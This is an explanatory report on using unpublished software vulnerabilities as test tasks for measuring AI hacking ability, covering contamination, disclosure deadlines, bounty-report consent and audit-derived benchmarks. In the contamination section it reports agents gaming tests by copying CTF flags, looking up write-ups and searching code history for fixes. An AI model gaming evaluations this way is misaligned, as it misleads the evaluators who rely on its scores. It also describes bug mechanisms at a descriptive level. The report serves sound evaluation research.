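# Using Real Unpublished Software Vulnerabilities as Test Tasks in AI Hacking Trials

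## What an unpublished bug tests that a published one does not

A vulnerability (or "bug") is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security, for instance to read private data, crash a machine or take control of it. AI models now find vulnerabilities in large numbers, and their developers and outside researchers run trials to measure how well the models do this, either alone or with people using them. Many thousands of bugs are public, usually along with the fix and often with a long explanation of how an attack would work. The model being tested may have read that explanation, so some trials use real bugs that nobody has published.

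### The life of a bug

A bug in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, is an example of such a flaw. According to FreeBSD's (2026) advisory, a routine copied part of an incoming network message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. An outsider could send an overlong message, overwrite the memory next to the block and run their own code on the server.

People have long found bugs of this sort by reading code or by fuzzing, feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. An AI agent, a language model that can run commands, works more like a person reading code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the AI company Anthropic that read the source, guess at a weakness, run the program to check the guess and try again.

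A suspected bug is confirmed by a proof of concept, an input or small program that triggers it. For memory errors, a tool called AddressSanitizer can serve as an oracle, an automatic check of whether the proof of concept works, because it reports when the running program touches memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's makers 112 bugs that an earlier model had found this way, and all 112 were real. Logic flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, are harder to confirm because the program does nothing such a tool could flag.

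FreeBSD's records and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, the company's own file on the FreeBSD bug, date the steps of its life.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2008 | A developer adds the faulty code | Zero-day |
| 19 March 2026 | Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reports the bug privately | Zero-day, known to a few people |
| 24 March 2026 | A FreeBSD developer writes the fix | Zero-day, known to a few people |
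| 26 March 2026 | The fix enters the release code; FreeBSD publishes its advisory | N-day |
| 2 June 2026 | Anthropic publishes its full report | N-day, with a detailed write-up |

A zero-day is an unpublished vulnerability with no available fix, though someone may know of it privately. The FreeBSD bug was a zero-day for more than seventeen years. An N-day is a vulnerability that someone has published or fixed, though many systems may still lack the fix. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses "zero-day" more narrowly, only for bugs that attackers exploited before a public patch was available.

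The week between report and fix is an example of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from a centre that handles such reports, describes the process as gathering information from finders and coordinating who receives it. Where several vendors ship the same code, they may agree on an embargo, during which everyone who knows of the bug keeps it private. CERT/CC recorded that Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, learned of a flaw in MIT's Kerberos login software on 24 August 2007, eleven days before the public did.

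A fix can reveal a bug before any announcement. In a note attached to the FreeBSD change, the developer markj (2026, *rpcsec_gss*) named the faulty function, the missing check and the consequence. The note is timestamped about three hours before the advisory, so the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible in public code and users receiving it, had already begun when the advisory appeared.

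The dates when a bug was introduced and patched can both mislead about when it was live. Carlini and colleagues found that a weakness introduced in 2003 into FFmpeg, a video library, became a vulnerability only when someone reorganised the code in 2010. *CyberGym* (2025), which presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built on 1,507 published bugs, reports 18 cases in which the official patch had not fully removed the flaw. An evaluator who needs a bug that was live in a particular month therefore has to run the code from that month.

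### Reasoning or recall

A model that finds the FreeBSD bug today may have worked through the code, or it may have retained the advisory, the patch or a write-up from its training data. Either way, it gets the same score. The security company Irregular makes this point in presenting *FrontierCyber*, its test suite built on real systems, saying that success on a known bug can mix reasoning with recall. Contamination means that a task's answer is in the model's training data or in material the model can reach during the test.

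Public tests do end up in training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a model given one question from HumanEval, an old set of programming exercises, answered it and then, unprompted, began writing out the next exercise in the set. The paper puts HumanEval's leakage at 73.8% for that model and 96.3% for another. The figures for security are lower but still concerning. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, cite a solution-leakage rate of about 14% for a frontier model on InterCode-CTF, a collection of hacking puzzles. When *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) restored the software names in a selected group of tasks that had hidden them, discovery rose by 19.58 percentage points.

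An agent can also look up the answer during the test. When *CTFusion* (2026) gave an agent web access on public hacking puzzles, the agent's success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs showed 71 attempts at cheating. In 63, the agent copied the "flag", the secret string that proves a solution, from an outside source, and in the other eight it looked up a write-up. Removing web access does not help if the answer is in the project's own files. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test on ordinary bugs rather than security ones, left later code changes in the history it gave to agents, and some agents searched for the fix there. Its check for leaked answers flagged 102 of one model's 360 attempts, but four after the later changes were removed.

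Evaluators have tried to keep published bugs usable as tests by choosing only recent ones or by removing names. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI systems for penetration testing, objects that choosing recent bugs merely delays contamination, since the next model will have a later training cutoff, and that a model can retain an attack pattern without its name.

*CyberGym*, by contrast, compared four models on bugs published before and after each model's training cutoff and found no statistically significant difference in success rates. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the earlier bugs and 5.6% of the later ones, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.13 on one test, 0.11 on the other). But the later group held only 142 bugs, of which GPT-4.1 reproduced eight, and with samples of that size only a drop of more than half in its success rate would have counted as significant. The main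 *CyberGym* task also gives the agent a description of the bug, so remembering an advisory would add little. Runs without the description are a better test of memory, and in those GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of all the bugs and 3.5% of the later ones (5 of 142). Memory seems to have helped the models of 2025 little, but they failed on most of the bugs, so this is only weak evidence that memory would be of little help to models that succeed on most.

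### Anthropic's reason for testing on new bugs

By April 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview, but only to selected organisations. Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons for moving from benchmarks to new bugs when they tested the model. It had mostly saturated their benchmarks, scoring too high for them to measure further improvement. Tests on known bugs also made it hard to tell a new capability from a remembered solution. When asked to exploit a set of old Linux bugs, the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. Carlini and colleagues argued that new bugs remove this doubt because "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

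The FreeBSD bug is one of their main examples and a good test of the claim. In September 2007, fourteen months before the faulty code entered FreeBSD, MIT (2007) published an advisory for the Kerberos flaw that Debian had learned of in August. The advisory describes a routine that does the same job as the faulty FreeBSD routine and has almost the same name. It copies data from a network message into a 128-byte block after checking only that the data do not exceed 400 bytes, and the FreeBSD routine has the same block size and limit. The advisory also includes the full patch. If a model was trained on a large part of the public web, its training data very probably included both the advisory and FreeBSD's source code.

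The find was not recall in the ordinary sense, because the 2007 advisory does not mention FreeBSD and someone still had to notice that a second program had the same gap. The advisory was on the open web for more than eighteen years before anyone reported the gap in the second program. Looking for bugs similar to a known one is also standard practice among human researchers, and a model that can do this across millions of lines of code has a useful ability.

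The discovery shows only that the model did not copy a report of this bug, which is less than "genuine" suggests. The FreeBSD case cannot settle whether the model could have recognised the flaw without having seen a nearly identical one. Carlini and colleagues come close to acknowledging this limit when they list an encyclopedic knowledge of earlier bugs among the reasons language models are good at the work. Anyone running a trial meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar flaws would have to search for published bugs similar to each one used.

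Another weakness in the claim is that it defines a zero-day as a bug "not previously known to exist", and nobody can establish that no one in the world knew of a bug. An evaluator can check whether it was published, but the search may miss an old mailing-list message or an unannounced fix in someone's copy of the code, which may still be in the training data. So an unpublished bug prevents the most direct form of recall, provided that it really is unpublished. The model can still use its general knowledge, as a human expert could.

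### Two ways to build the task

Evaluators use unpublished bugs in two designs. In a known-answer task, they give the model or participant software containing a bug they know about but don't disclose, and score whether it is found. In an open-search task, such as Anthropic's search of FreeBSD, they provide current software in which they know of no bug, and score whatever the model or participant reports. Both designs aim to be held-out tasks, meaning that the test items are kept out of everything the model or participant could have learned from or can look up.

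| | Known-answer task | Open-search task |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an answer key? | Yes, for the chosen bug | No; evaluators must verify each finding |
| Is the total number of bugs known? | No, but the number of targets is | No |
| Must evaluators hold a secret? | Yes, from the start | Not at first; each find then becomes one |
| Can they reuse the task? | Yes, until the bug becomes public | The software, yes; a disclosed find, no |

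An answer key makes scoring quick, but somebody has to check it. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 *CyberGym* tasks and judged the materials of 338 inconsistent. In 110 of those, the description and the patch both pointed to a different defect from the one in the reference crash report. An answer key also covers only the intended bug. While trying to reproduce old bugs, agents in the *CyberGym* tests found nine new ones, which had been in the code for 969 days on average, but the benchmark's scoring gave no credit for them. An evaluator using a known-answer task needs a rule for participants who miss the target bug but find another real one.

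The total number of vulnerabilities matters because a score is normally a fraction. Shi and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the vulnerabilities in a codebase, so the share of a fixed list that an agent finds is a biased measure of its ability. Many flaws can go unlisted even in a widely used program such as curl, which transfers data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Daniel Stenberg (2026) writes that AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred fixes to curl before Anthropic's model found another vulnerability. A known-answer task at least allows a score such as "six of the ten targets", but an open search gives a count without a total, and an empty result may mean a weak model or clean code.

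The known-answer design requires evaluators to keep the vulnerability secret. They hold a working attack on software in use, and the longer they keep it for testing, the longer users go without a fix. Open search starts with no secret to keep, and evaluators can report what it finds straight to the maintainer.

A known-answer task can be reused on one model after another while the bug stays private. Publication turns it into an N-day task, which still has some value. *HoF-Bench* (2026) collects 95 published bugs, all discovered by AI, and tests whether other models can find them again from the source code. Most can, but no single run finds them all, and four passes found roughly 12 to 20 more than one pass did. The same variation applies to unpublished bugs, so a trial that allows only one attempt will understate what a patient attacker could do.

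An uplift trial compares how people with and without AI help perform on the same tasks. The organisers usually assign participants to the two groups at random, and the difference in results is the uplift. A published bug can bias this comparison in either direction. The AI may reproduce the advisory, which inflates the uplift, or the people without AI may find the advisory through a search engine, which shrinks it. A known-answer task suits such a trial because everyone looks for the same bug and is scored by the same rule. Open search can work if both groups get the same software and the same amount of time, but one or two lucky finds may then decide the outcome.

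Planting bugs would let evaluators avoid most of these difficulties, but planted bugs don't test the same thing as real ones. A planted bug is new, endangers nobody and, as Irregular notes, has a difficulty known from how it was built. However, Shi and colleagues observe that synthetic bugs rarely match the depth of real ones, which may depend on conditions spread over many parts of a program. *OpenAnt* (2026) adds that synthetic test suites contain structural quirks that can point to the answer, and cites work in which AI detors did substantially worse on bugs from real projects than on synthetic ones. Unlike planted bugs, real unpublished bugs in well-tested software have also survived years of review and fuzzing, which have already removed most of the easy ones.

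## Obtaining bugs from bounty programmes and from vendors under embargo

One source of bugs for known-answer tasks is the reports that software companies receive every day through bug bounties, programmes that pay outside researchers to report vulnerabilities. Many companies run theirs on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which takes in the reports, helps to check them and passes on the payments. An evaluator who got access to a confirmed bug before its publication would also get an answer key. However, several parties have to agree to share the bug, and it may not stay unpublished for long.

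### From a report to a test task

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built the test tasks in *BountyBench* from 40 real bounties in 25 open-source systems. All 40 reports were already public, but turning a secret report into a task takes much the same work. One bounty was for a bug in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. A researcher had noticed that a logged-in user could delete someone else's project because the code never checked whether the user had permission. The report gave a title, the affected version and lines of code, and the steps of the attack.

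In the next step, triage, staff at the platform or the vendor try to reproduce the attack and decide what to do with the report. On Bugcrowd, they reject a report if it is invalid or out of scope, mark it as a duplicate if someone has already reported the bug, and otherwise class it as unique (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025, *Platform Openness*). An evaluator would want a bug with no duplicates, since a duplicate shows that at least two people have found it. Duplicates can still arrive after triage, so it is worth checking with the vendor again on the day of the test.

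Once the vendor, platform and reporter agree to share the bug, the evaluator needs the vulnerable version of the software, the proof of concept and the root cause, meaning the coding mistake that makes the attack possible. In Lunary's case, the root cause was a database command that deleted a project by its number without checking which organisation owned it.

Zhang and colleagues say that turning these materials into a task that runs and is scored automatically takes a lot of labour. The reports often left out steps, and attacks that worked by hand were hard to automate. For each system, the team installed the software, started its servers and filled its databases. For each bug, they prepared an exploit (a program that carries out the attack), a patch and checks that the software still worked normally. The Lunary exploit, for example, logs in as one user and tries to delete another user's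 project, and a separate program checks the database to see whether the project is gone.

Evaluators need the patch for scoring. When an agent in *BountyBench* submits an exploit, the evaluators run it on the vulnerable version and on copies that each have one known bug fixed. If the exploit works on the vulnerable version but fails on one of the copies, the agent has found the bug fixed in that copy. This method works for flaws like Lunary's, which cause no crash for a tool to detect. A vendor may not have a patch yet during an embargo, so the evaluator may have to write one. The evaluator should then give it to the vendor immediately, even though an early fix would shorten the trial.

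The trial has to finish before the vendor publishes the bug or the fix.

*BountyBench* used published reports, so it needed no consent and had no deadline, and other researchers can repeat its tests. Models may have seen these reports in training, although Zhang and colleagues favoured recent bounties, with 85% published in 2024 or 2025. In their tests, which allowed up to three attempts per task, the best agent found 12.5% of the bugs (five of the 40) without a hint. When agents received a description of the bug and only had to exploit it, the best score was 67.5%. Using sealed reports in the same framework would make later models' scores easier to trust.

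Vendors also paid an award for each bounty bug, which gives an outside measure of how much the bug mattered. The *BountyBench* awards ranged from $10 to $30,485. The best agent found five bugs worth $3,720 in total, so it missed the most expensive ones.

### Who owns the report and who must agree

HackerOne (2026) claims no ownership of the reports on its platform. Under its terms for researchers, in force since May 2026, the reporter grants two permanent licences. One lets HackerOne use the report for its business purposes, including developing its products. The other lets the vendor copy, adapt and distribute the report "in connection with the Customer's use and receipt of the Services". HackerOne and the vendor can each pass their licence on to others.

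On a generous reading, a vendor could therefore give a report to an evaluator without asking the reporter. That seems a weak basis for a trial, because testing another company's AI model has little to do with the vendor's use of a bounty platform, and a reporter could reasonably object. The terms of individual programmes raise the same problem. Reporters in Anthropic's own bounty programme agree that the company may share their data with third parties as needed "to address any vulnerabilities". Using a bug as a test question does not address the vulnerability unless the evaluator also supplies a fix.

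To be safe, evaluators should ask the reporter for written consent to the trial itself. The vendor must also agree, because a leak would harm its users and only the vendor can supply a closed product's source code. The platform must agree too if the report and its discussion come from its systems. Vendors may also want to control what evaluators publish. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview, asked for confidentiality agreements, and Tech Brew reports that Anthropic later loosened them so that more findings could be shared. Evaluators should settle before the trial whether they can publish the results, and in how much detail.

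Zrahia and colleagues worked from records of more than 480,000 submissions, which Bugcrowd gave Tel Aviv University under a data transfer agreement. The records covered every public and private programme from 2012 to mid-2021 and included the date, outcome and priority of each submission, with identities removed. So a platform can be willing to share data with researchers. But a working attack on software in use is far more dangerous to hand over than old, anonymised records, and a vendor or reporter who agreed to share such records might well refuse to share the attack.

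Researchers have already objected to companies training AI on their bug reports. After HackerOne launched an automated penetration testing service, some asked whether it had trained its AI agents on their submissions. SC Media reports that the company's chief executive, Kara Sprague, denied this, and that Bugcrowd and another platform, Intigriti, also have policies against such training. Singh and Prins (2026), in *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, say that HackerOne's AI suppliers may not keep the data or train on it. HackerOne's agents do still read reports to check them. The blog The CyberSec Guru argues in *What Happened to HackerOne?* that a promise not to train a model leaves open how long a company keeps a report and what else the company may develop from it.

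Reporters would have stronger grounds for the same objection to a trial. Running a model on a task does not train it, but the transcript would contain the vulnerable code and, if the model succeeded, the answer. If the developer kept that transcript and trained on it, the reporter's work would have improved the model and the task would no longer be held out. An agreement could let the evaluator keep the transcripts for scoring while the model's developer keeps nothing. That would not satisfy a reporter who worries about being replaced. Sprague also said that HackerOne's AI was not meant to replace researchers, which suggests that some of them feared it was. A fee for each report used in a trial might persuade some of these reporters to agree.

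Private programmes, which only invited researchers can join, offer an evaluator several advantages over public ones. The vendor knows who the researchers are and can ask for consent when it invites them. Zrahia and colleagues found that private programmes were more likely to receive unique discoveries and less likely to receive duplicates. Their data predate current AI models, but the pattern seems to have held. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026) writes that the surge of AI-assisted reports at HackerOne affected public programmes more, especially those covering open-source code, where several researchers run similar AI scanners on the same files and report the same bugs.

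Open-source software is the easiest material for building tasks, but closed code from a private programme is less likely to be in a model's training data. Using closed code, however, makes the evaluator depend on the vendor for everything. Zrahia and colleagues also found that private programmes slow down with age, so a single partner may not supply enough bugs for a second trial.

### How many days remain for testing

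Finders set deadlines because some vendors would otherwise leave a bug unfixed for years. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for bugs in widely used software, long gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and then waited another 30 for users to install it. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now publishes bugs 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists, with few exceptions. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

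Anthropic has set a 90-day disclosure deadline for bugs found by its models, and has waited 45 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens both periods for bugs the company reports from 1 January 2027. The deadline will be 30 days for bugs of high or critical severity and 45 days for others, and the wait after a patch will be 30 days. Both organisations give the same reason, which is that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find a bug during the embargo, so a long embargo protects users less than it did.

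The additional 45 days in Anthropic's old policy do not give a trial more time, because they begin when a patch is available, and by then the bug is an N-day. VulnCheck, a security company, complained that the policy contradicted itself by promising to share details after 90 days or on the release of a patch, whichever came first, but also to wait 45 days after a patch. The two clauses are consistent if the first refers to a short notice and the second to the full write-up.

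Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the coordination centre CERT/CC publishes bugs 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop environment for Linux, shortened its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for bugs reported since August. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), however, set no default deadline for the bugs that OpenAI finds in other people's software.

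The time left for a trial is the deadline minus the days spent on triage, getting consent and building the task. Triage time varies. Lee reports that HackerOne confirmed or rejected 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October 2026, but Zhang and colleagues describe exchanges between reporters and vendors that last weeks or months. The table below shows the time left in two invented cases. The fast case allows one day for triage and seven days for consent and building, and the slow case allows 14 days for triage and 28 for the rest.

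| Deadline after report | Where it applies | Test days, fast case | Test days, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Project Zero until February 2027; Anthropic's reports made before 2027 | 82 | 48 |
| 60 days | Project Zero from February 2027 | 52 | 18 |
| 45 days | CERT/CC; Anthropic's less severe bugs from January 2027 | 37 | 3 |
| 30 days | GNOME; Anthropic's severe bugs from January 2027; Project Zero from January 2028 | 22 | None |

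These are upper limits, because a fix can arrive long before the deadline. FreeBSD published its fix seven days after Carlini's report, so even the fast case, which needs eight days of preparation, would have left no time to test. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* extends the deadline by 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress, and in November 2026 the company gave another 30 days to maintainers whose serious bugs had passed the 90-day limit. An evaluator cannot plan around extensions, though, and should not ask for one, because users would then wait longer for a fix.

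An evaluator can save time by agreeing terms with a vendor and getting its product running in a test environment before any bug arrives. Most of the installation work in *BountyBench* concerned the software rather than the flaw, so an evaluator who had prepared this way would only need to add the exploit, the patch and the scoring program. With a 30-day deadline, this may be the only practical way to run a trial on more than a handful of bugs.

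Early fixes also bias the selection. The bugs that stay secret long enough for a trial are the ones that vendors are slow to fix, either because the repair is difficult or because the project is understaffed. These bugs may be unusually easy or hard to find, and a score on them may not carry over to bugs that a large vendor fixes in a week.

The private mailing list for Linux distributions (linux-distros) is a poor source, although many serious bugs pass through it. Security teams at organisations that package and ship Linux use it to prepare their updates together. Openwall allows embargoes of up to 14 days but prefers fewer than seven, according to its *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. From January to October 2026 the list handled 139 reports, for which Openwall gives a median embargo of 6.73 days. Triage is usually over by the time a bug reaches the list, but taking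 seven days to get consent and build the task would still use up the median embargo. The list's rules are a bigger obstacle than the short embargoes. Members may use the reports only to get the bug fixed and, in rare cases, to protect their own essential systems, and they may not share them outside their team unless the reporter explicitly approves. An evaluator who wanted one of these bugs would have to get it from the reporter.

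Some bugs are never embargoed. GNOME notes that the Linux kernel project immediately publishes reports that appear to come from AI, because it assumes attackers with the same tools already know about the bug. GNOME considered this too extreme for its own maintainers. If more projects adopt the kernel's rule, bugs found with AI will become useless for these trials as soon as someone reports them.

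### Fixed bugs whose reports stay locked

A vendor often keeps a report private for a time after fixing the bug, so that users can update before attackers see the details. Google publishes all vulnerability reports for its Chrome browser after a delay. Google's *Expanding Transparency* extends automatic publication to reports in the company's main bounty programme that were submitted since 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. Google will wait at least 30 days after the fix before publishing them.

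Bugs that are already fixed but have no proof of concept online can appeal to evaluators, because the vendor has less to fear from a leak. If the software is open source, however, the fix is in the public code, and Silvanovich writes that attackers using language models can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately. A model under test could do the same if it had access to the patched code, or it might have seen the change in training.

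People can also recognise a security fix when its purpose isn't explained. jefftk's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a Linux developer who followed the usual procedure of fixing a flaw openly while telling only a closed list why it mattered. Someone outside the list noticed the change, understood what it implied and posted about it, and the embargo ended. Openwall generally treats a bug as public once its fix is in a public repository, which is a sensible rule for evaluators too.

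A locked report is still useful for testing whether a model can exploit a bug rather than find it, because the patch shows where the flaw is but much less about how to use it to take control of the machine. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests exploitation on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 41 patched bugs reported in 2024 or later, with 16 automatic checks that measure how far an agent gets between reaching the vulnerable code and running its own code. The agent works on the source code from before the fix.

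Mythos Preview was the only agent to reach the top level in the main *ExploitBench* runs, and it did so in roughly 18 of the 21 cases where it reached the level below. GPT-5.5 reached that lower level on two bugs, and the remaining agents never did. An evaluator with access to locked reports could make such a result easier to interpret by choosing bugs with no public exploit. The same bugs would be only slightly better than ordinary N-days for testing discovery.

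### Legal limits on passing on an unfixed bug

Some countries restrict who may receive an unpublished vulnerability, even if a contract allows it to be shared. China's Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, in force since September 2021, bar anyone from giving unpublished vulnerability information to organisations or individuals abroad, other than the product's provider. A researcher in China can therefore report a bug to an American vendor but cannot lawfully send the same report to an American evaluator. The regulations also require a vendor to report a vulnerability in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, so the ministry may know about a bug before an evaluator has begun to build the task.

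Export controls are less clear. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries on exports with military uses, members control technology for developing "intrusion software", which can include a detailed account of how to exploit a bug. Since 2017 the controls have exempted vulnerability disclosure, but only to the people responsible for fixing the bug or coordinating the fix. That excludes an evaluator running a test, unless the vendor has also given it a part in the repair. The controls don't cover information already in the public domain, so they didn't affect *BountyBench*, which used published reports, but an unpublished report sent across a border might need a licence. HackerOne's terms put some of the responsibility on reporters, who promise when they submit a bug that neither HackerOne's use of their data nor the vendor's will break export-control law. Few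 reporters can have had an AI trial in mind when they agreed to this.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is less of an obstacle. According to TechInformed, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and wider duties, including a policy for coordinated disclosure, follow in December 2027. The first warning to the authorities is due within 24 hours. Neither a private bounty report nor a test on the evaluator's own machines triggers the reporting duty, because the Act defines active exploitation as the work of a malicious actor on a system without its owner's permission. If attackers started using the bug during a trial, the vendor would have to notify the authorities. The evaluators should stop the trial at that point anyway, so that it does not delay the fix.

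### How AI changed the supply in 2026

AI greatly increased the number of bug reports in 2026. Lee says the increase at HackerOne began in February, and by the third quarter the platform was receiving 130% more reports than a year earlier. HackerOne began requiring proof of identity from anyone reporting to a paid programme, and its AI agents now handle nearly half of all reports, closing those that are clearly spam, duplicates or irrelevant. The CyberSec Guru cites HackerOne figures of 46,947 submissions in March, about a quarter of them valid, which would mean more than 11,000 real findings that month.

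Some open-source projects could not cope with the increase. The team behind Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, many of them poor. It restricted reporting on HackerOne to researchers with a good enough record there, and new researchers now have to contact the team directly (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Node.js later paused its bounty programme after losing the funding for it. The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after a run of worthless AI-written reports.

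Curl continued to receive reports after it stopped paying for them. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that they now arrive at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that their quality is higher than ever. An evaluator therefore does not need a bounty programme to find a partner with unpublished bugs. But Stenberg also says that he spends nearly all his working days on these reports and that the backlog takes a mental toll. A maintainer in that position has no time to prepare bugs for someone else's experiment, so the evaluator would have to prepare them and ideally help with the fixes.

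The number of unfixed bugs has also grown, because finding bugs has become quicker than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for only 629. The more than 4,000 bugs without a known patch could supply many trials. However, Claude models found them all, so another Claude model would probably do well on a test drawn from them, and evaluators would learn little about the bugs that Claude misses.

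The same bias is now entering the bounty queues, where a growing share of reports comes from people using AI. These bugs are also less likely to stay secret. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which suggests that people with similar tools keep finding the same flaws. More reports therefore do not mean an equal increase in good test items. An evaluator choosing from a 2026 queue should record how each bug was found and with which model, if any, and include some bugs that people found without AI, even if those take longer to collect.

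## Obtaining bugs from fresh code audits and from researchers' own finds

An evaluator who wants bugs found by people, without waiting for bounty reports, can use a security audit. The owner of a program hires specialists to search its code for a fixed period and report what they find. Their findings can serve as the answer key for a known-answer task. Because an audit has start and end dates, the owner and the evaluator can agree on a timetable for the trial before anyone has found a bug.

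### Turning an audit into test tasks

The evaluator first saves a copy of exactly what the auditors receive, with its change history up to that day. Developers may begin repairs during the audit, so a later copy might lack some of the bugs or contain a change that points to one. When the auditors finish, they give their findings only to the code's owner and the evaluator. The evaluator writes a proof of concept for each finding that lacks one, runs it against the saved copy and discards the findings that fail. The trial takes place while the developers prepare their fixes, and afterwards the owner releases the fixes and the report. If the fixes are ready early, the owner should release them and the trial should end.

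One audit may not yield many tasks. The report that curl (2022) published lists 15 findings from auditors who had full access to the source code, documentation and fuzzing tools. Two were high severity, five low, six informational and two undetermined. Informational findings are usually advice rather than vulnerabilities, which leaves at most nine targets. Smaller reviews give even fewer. Trail of Bits' *Franklin Templeton BenjiSwap Contract* (2025) reports two findings from a week's work, one low severity and one informational. An evaluator who needs 30 targets would therefore have to combine several audits.

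Audit contests are another source of bugs. Independent auditors compete to find bugs in the same code within a fixed period, and the best finds earn money. One auditor's record, Sherlock's *Tenalia Audits*, lists findings from open contests but notes that those from private contests are not public. The hosts and owners of private contests therefore hold unpublished findings that could be used to grade an AI's results, though many of these bugs may already have fixes.

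### The Tempo findings in EVMbench

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, may have used unpublished audit findings. It tests AI agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the benchmark draws on 117 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, most of them open contests, and adds scenarios from the security auditing of Tempo, a blockchain for payments. Yukseloglu (2026), writing for Paradigm in *EVMbench*, mentions "custom tasks from unreleased contracts".

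Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm says whether the Tempo bugs were still unpublished when the agents took the test. Paradigm's wording suggests that the Tempo code was private at some point. OpenAI's announcement also attributes the benchmark's vulnerabilities to contests on the platform Code4rena and calls those in its exploitation tasks publicly documented. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) counts 120 vulnerabilities and attributes all of them to Code4rena, but OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart contract auditor, reviewed the dataset and found tasks on several Tempo contracts. OpenAI has since released the tasks, so they can no longer be held out from new models.

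The answer key for the Tempo tasks also had errors. OpenZeppelin judged four of the "high severity" findings invalid, all about Tempo. One was that an attacker could drain deposits by forcing a subtraction below zero, which would wrap round to a huge number, but the contract's version of its programming language cancels any transaction in which this happens. Another was that a user could cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address, which the second needs.

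An agent would lose marks for correctly ignoring these four "bugs" and gain marks for repeating the auditors' mistake. OpenZeppelin checked only audits from after August 2025, so its review does not show that the older contest findings contain fewer errors. But fewer outsiders have had a chance to dispute a private finding, so it is more important to run every exploit against the frozen code before the trial.

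Peng and colleagues tested agents on fresh bugs without keeping any secret. About 36 of the 40 EVMbench projects date from before August 2025, so models may have seen their audit reports in training. The team collected 22 attacks that hit live contracts after mid-February 2026 and tested agents on them by 8 March. The best agent detected 65% of these bugs, compared with a best score of 47.5% on the EVMbench tasks, but no agent completed an attack in any of the 110 agent-incident pairs.

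The higher detection score does not rule out that memory helped on EVMbench, because the tasks differed. Each of the 22 incidents had one serious flaw, and nearly every agent spotted six of these flaws, many of them well-known types of mistake. The exploitation task was stricter than EVMbench's, since agents had to make a profit on a copy of the real blockchain without hints. Testing soon after publication avoids the risk of leaking a dangerous bug, but the set has to be replaced for each new generation of models. The set also contains only bugs that somebody thought worth attacking.

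### Heelan's experiment with a Linux bug

A researcher who has found a bug by hand knows one correct answer to check a model's output against. The security researcher Sean Heelan used such a bug in 2025 to test o3, a model that OpenAI had just released. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes how he audited ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and found a "use-after-free". With this type of bug, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, even though an attacker may have put something else there by then.

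Heelan's bug was in the login code. When a client that was already logged in tried to log in again through Kerberos, ksmbd discarded its record of the current user. The developers appear to have assumed that the new login would replace the record or that nothing would use the old one, but an attacker could make both assumptions false.

For the test, Heelan gave o3 code and written instructions but no tools, so it could not run the program or search the web. Heelan told it to look for use-after-free bugs, explained what ksmbd does and who might attack it, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The code consisted of the login routine, the functions it called, up to three calls deep, and the routines that read and sort network messages. That came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens (fragments of text a model processes). In a harder version, Heelan supplied the routines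 for every ksmbd command at once.

| Model | Code supplied | Runs | Runs that found the known bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 lines (about 27,000 tokens) | 100 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 lines | 100 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 lines | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 12,000 lines (about 100,000 tokens) | 100 | 1 |

In the shorter test, o3 concluded in 66 runs that there was no bug, and Heelan counted 28 other reports as false positives. Adding the eight hits gives 102, so either one of the counts is slightly off or some runs were counted twice. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but chance could easily explain a difference of eight hits to three. The drop from eight hits to one when o3 had more code to read is less likely to be due to chance.

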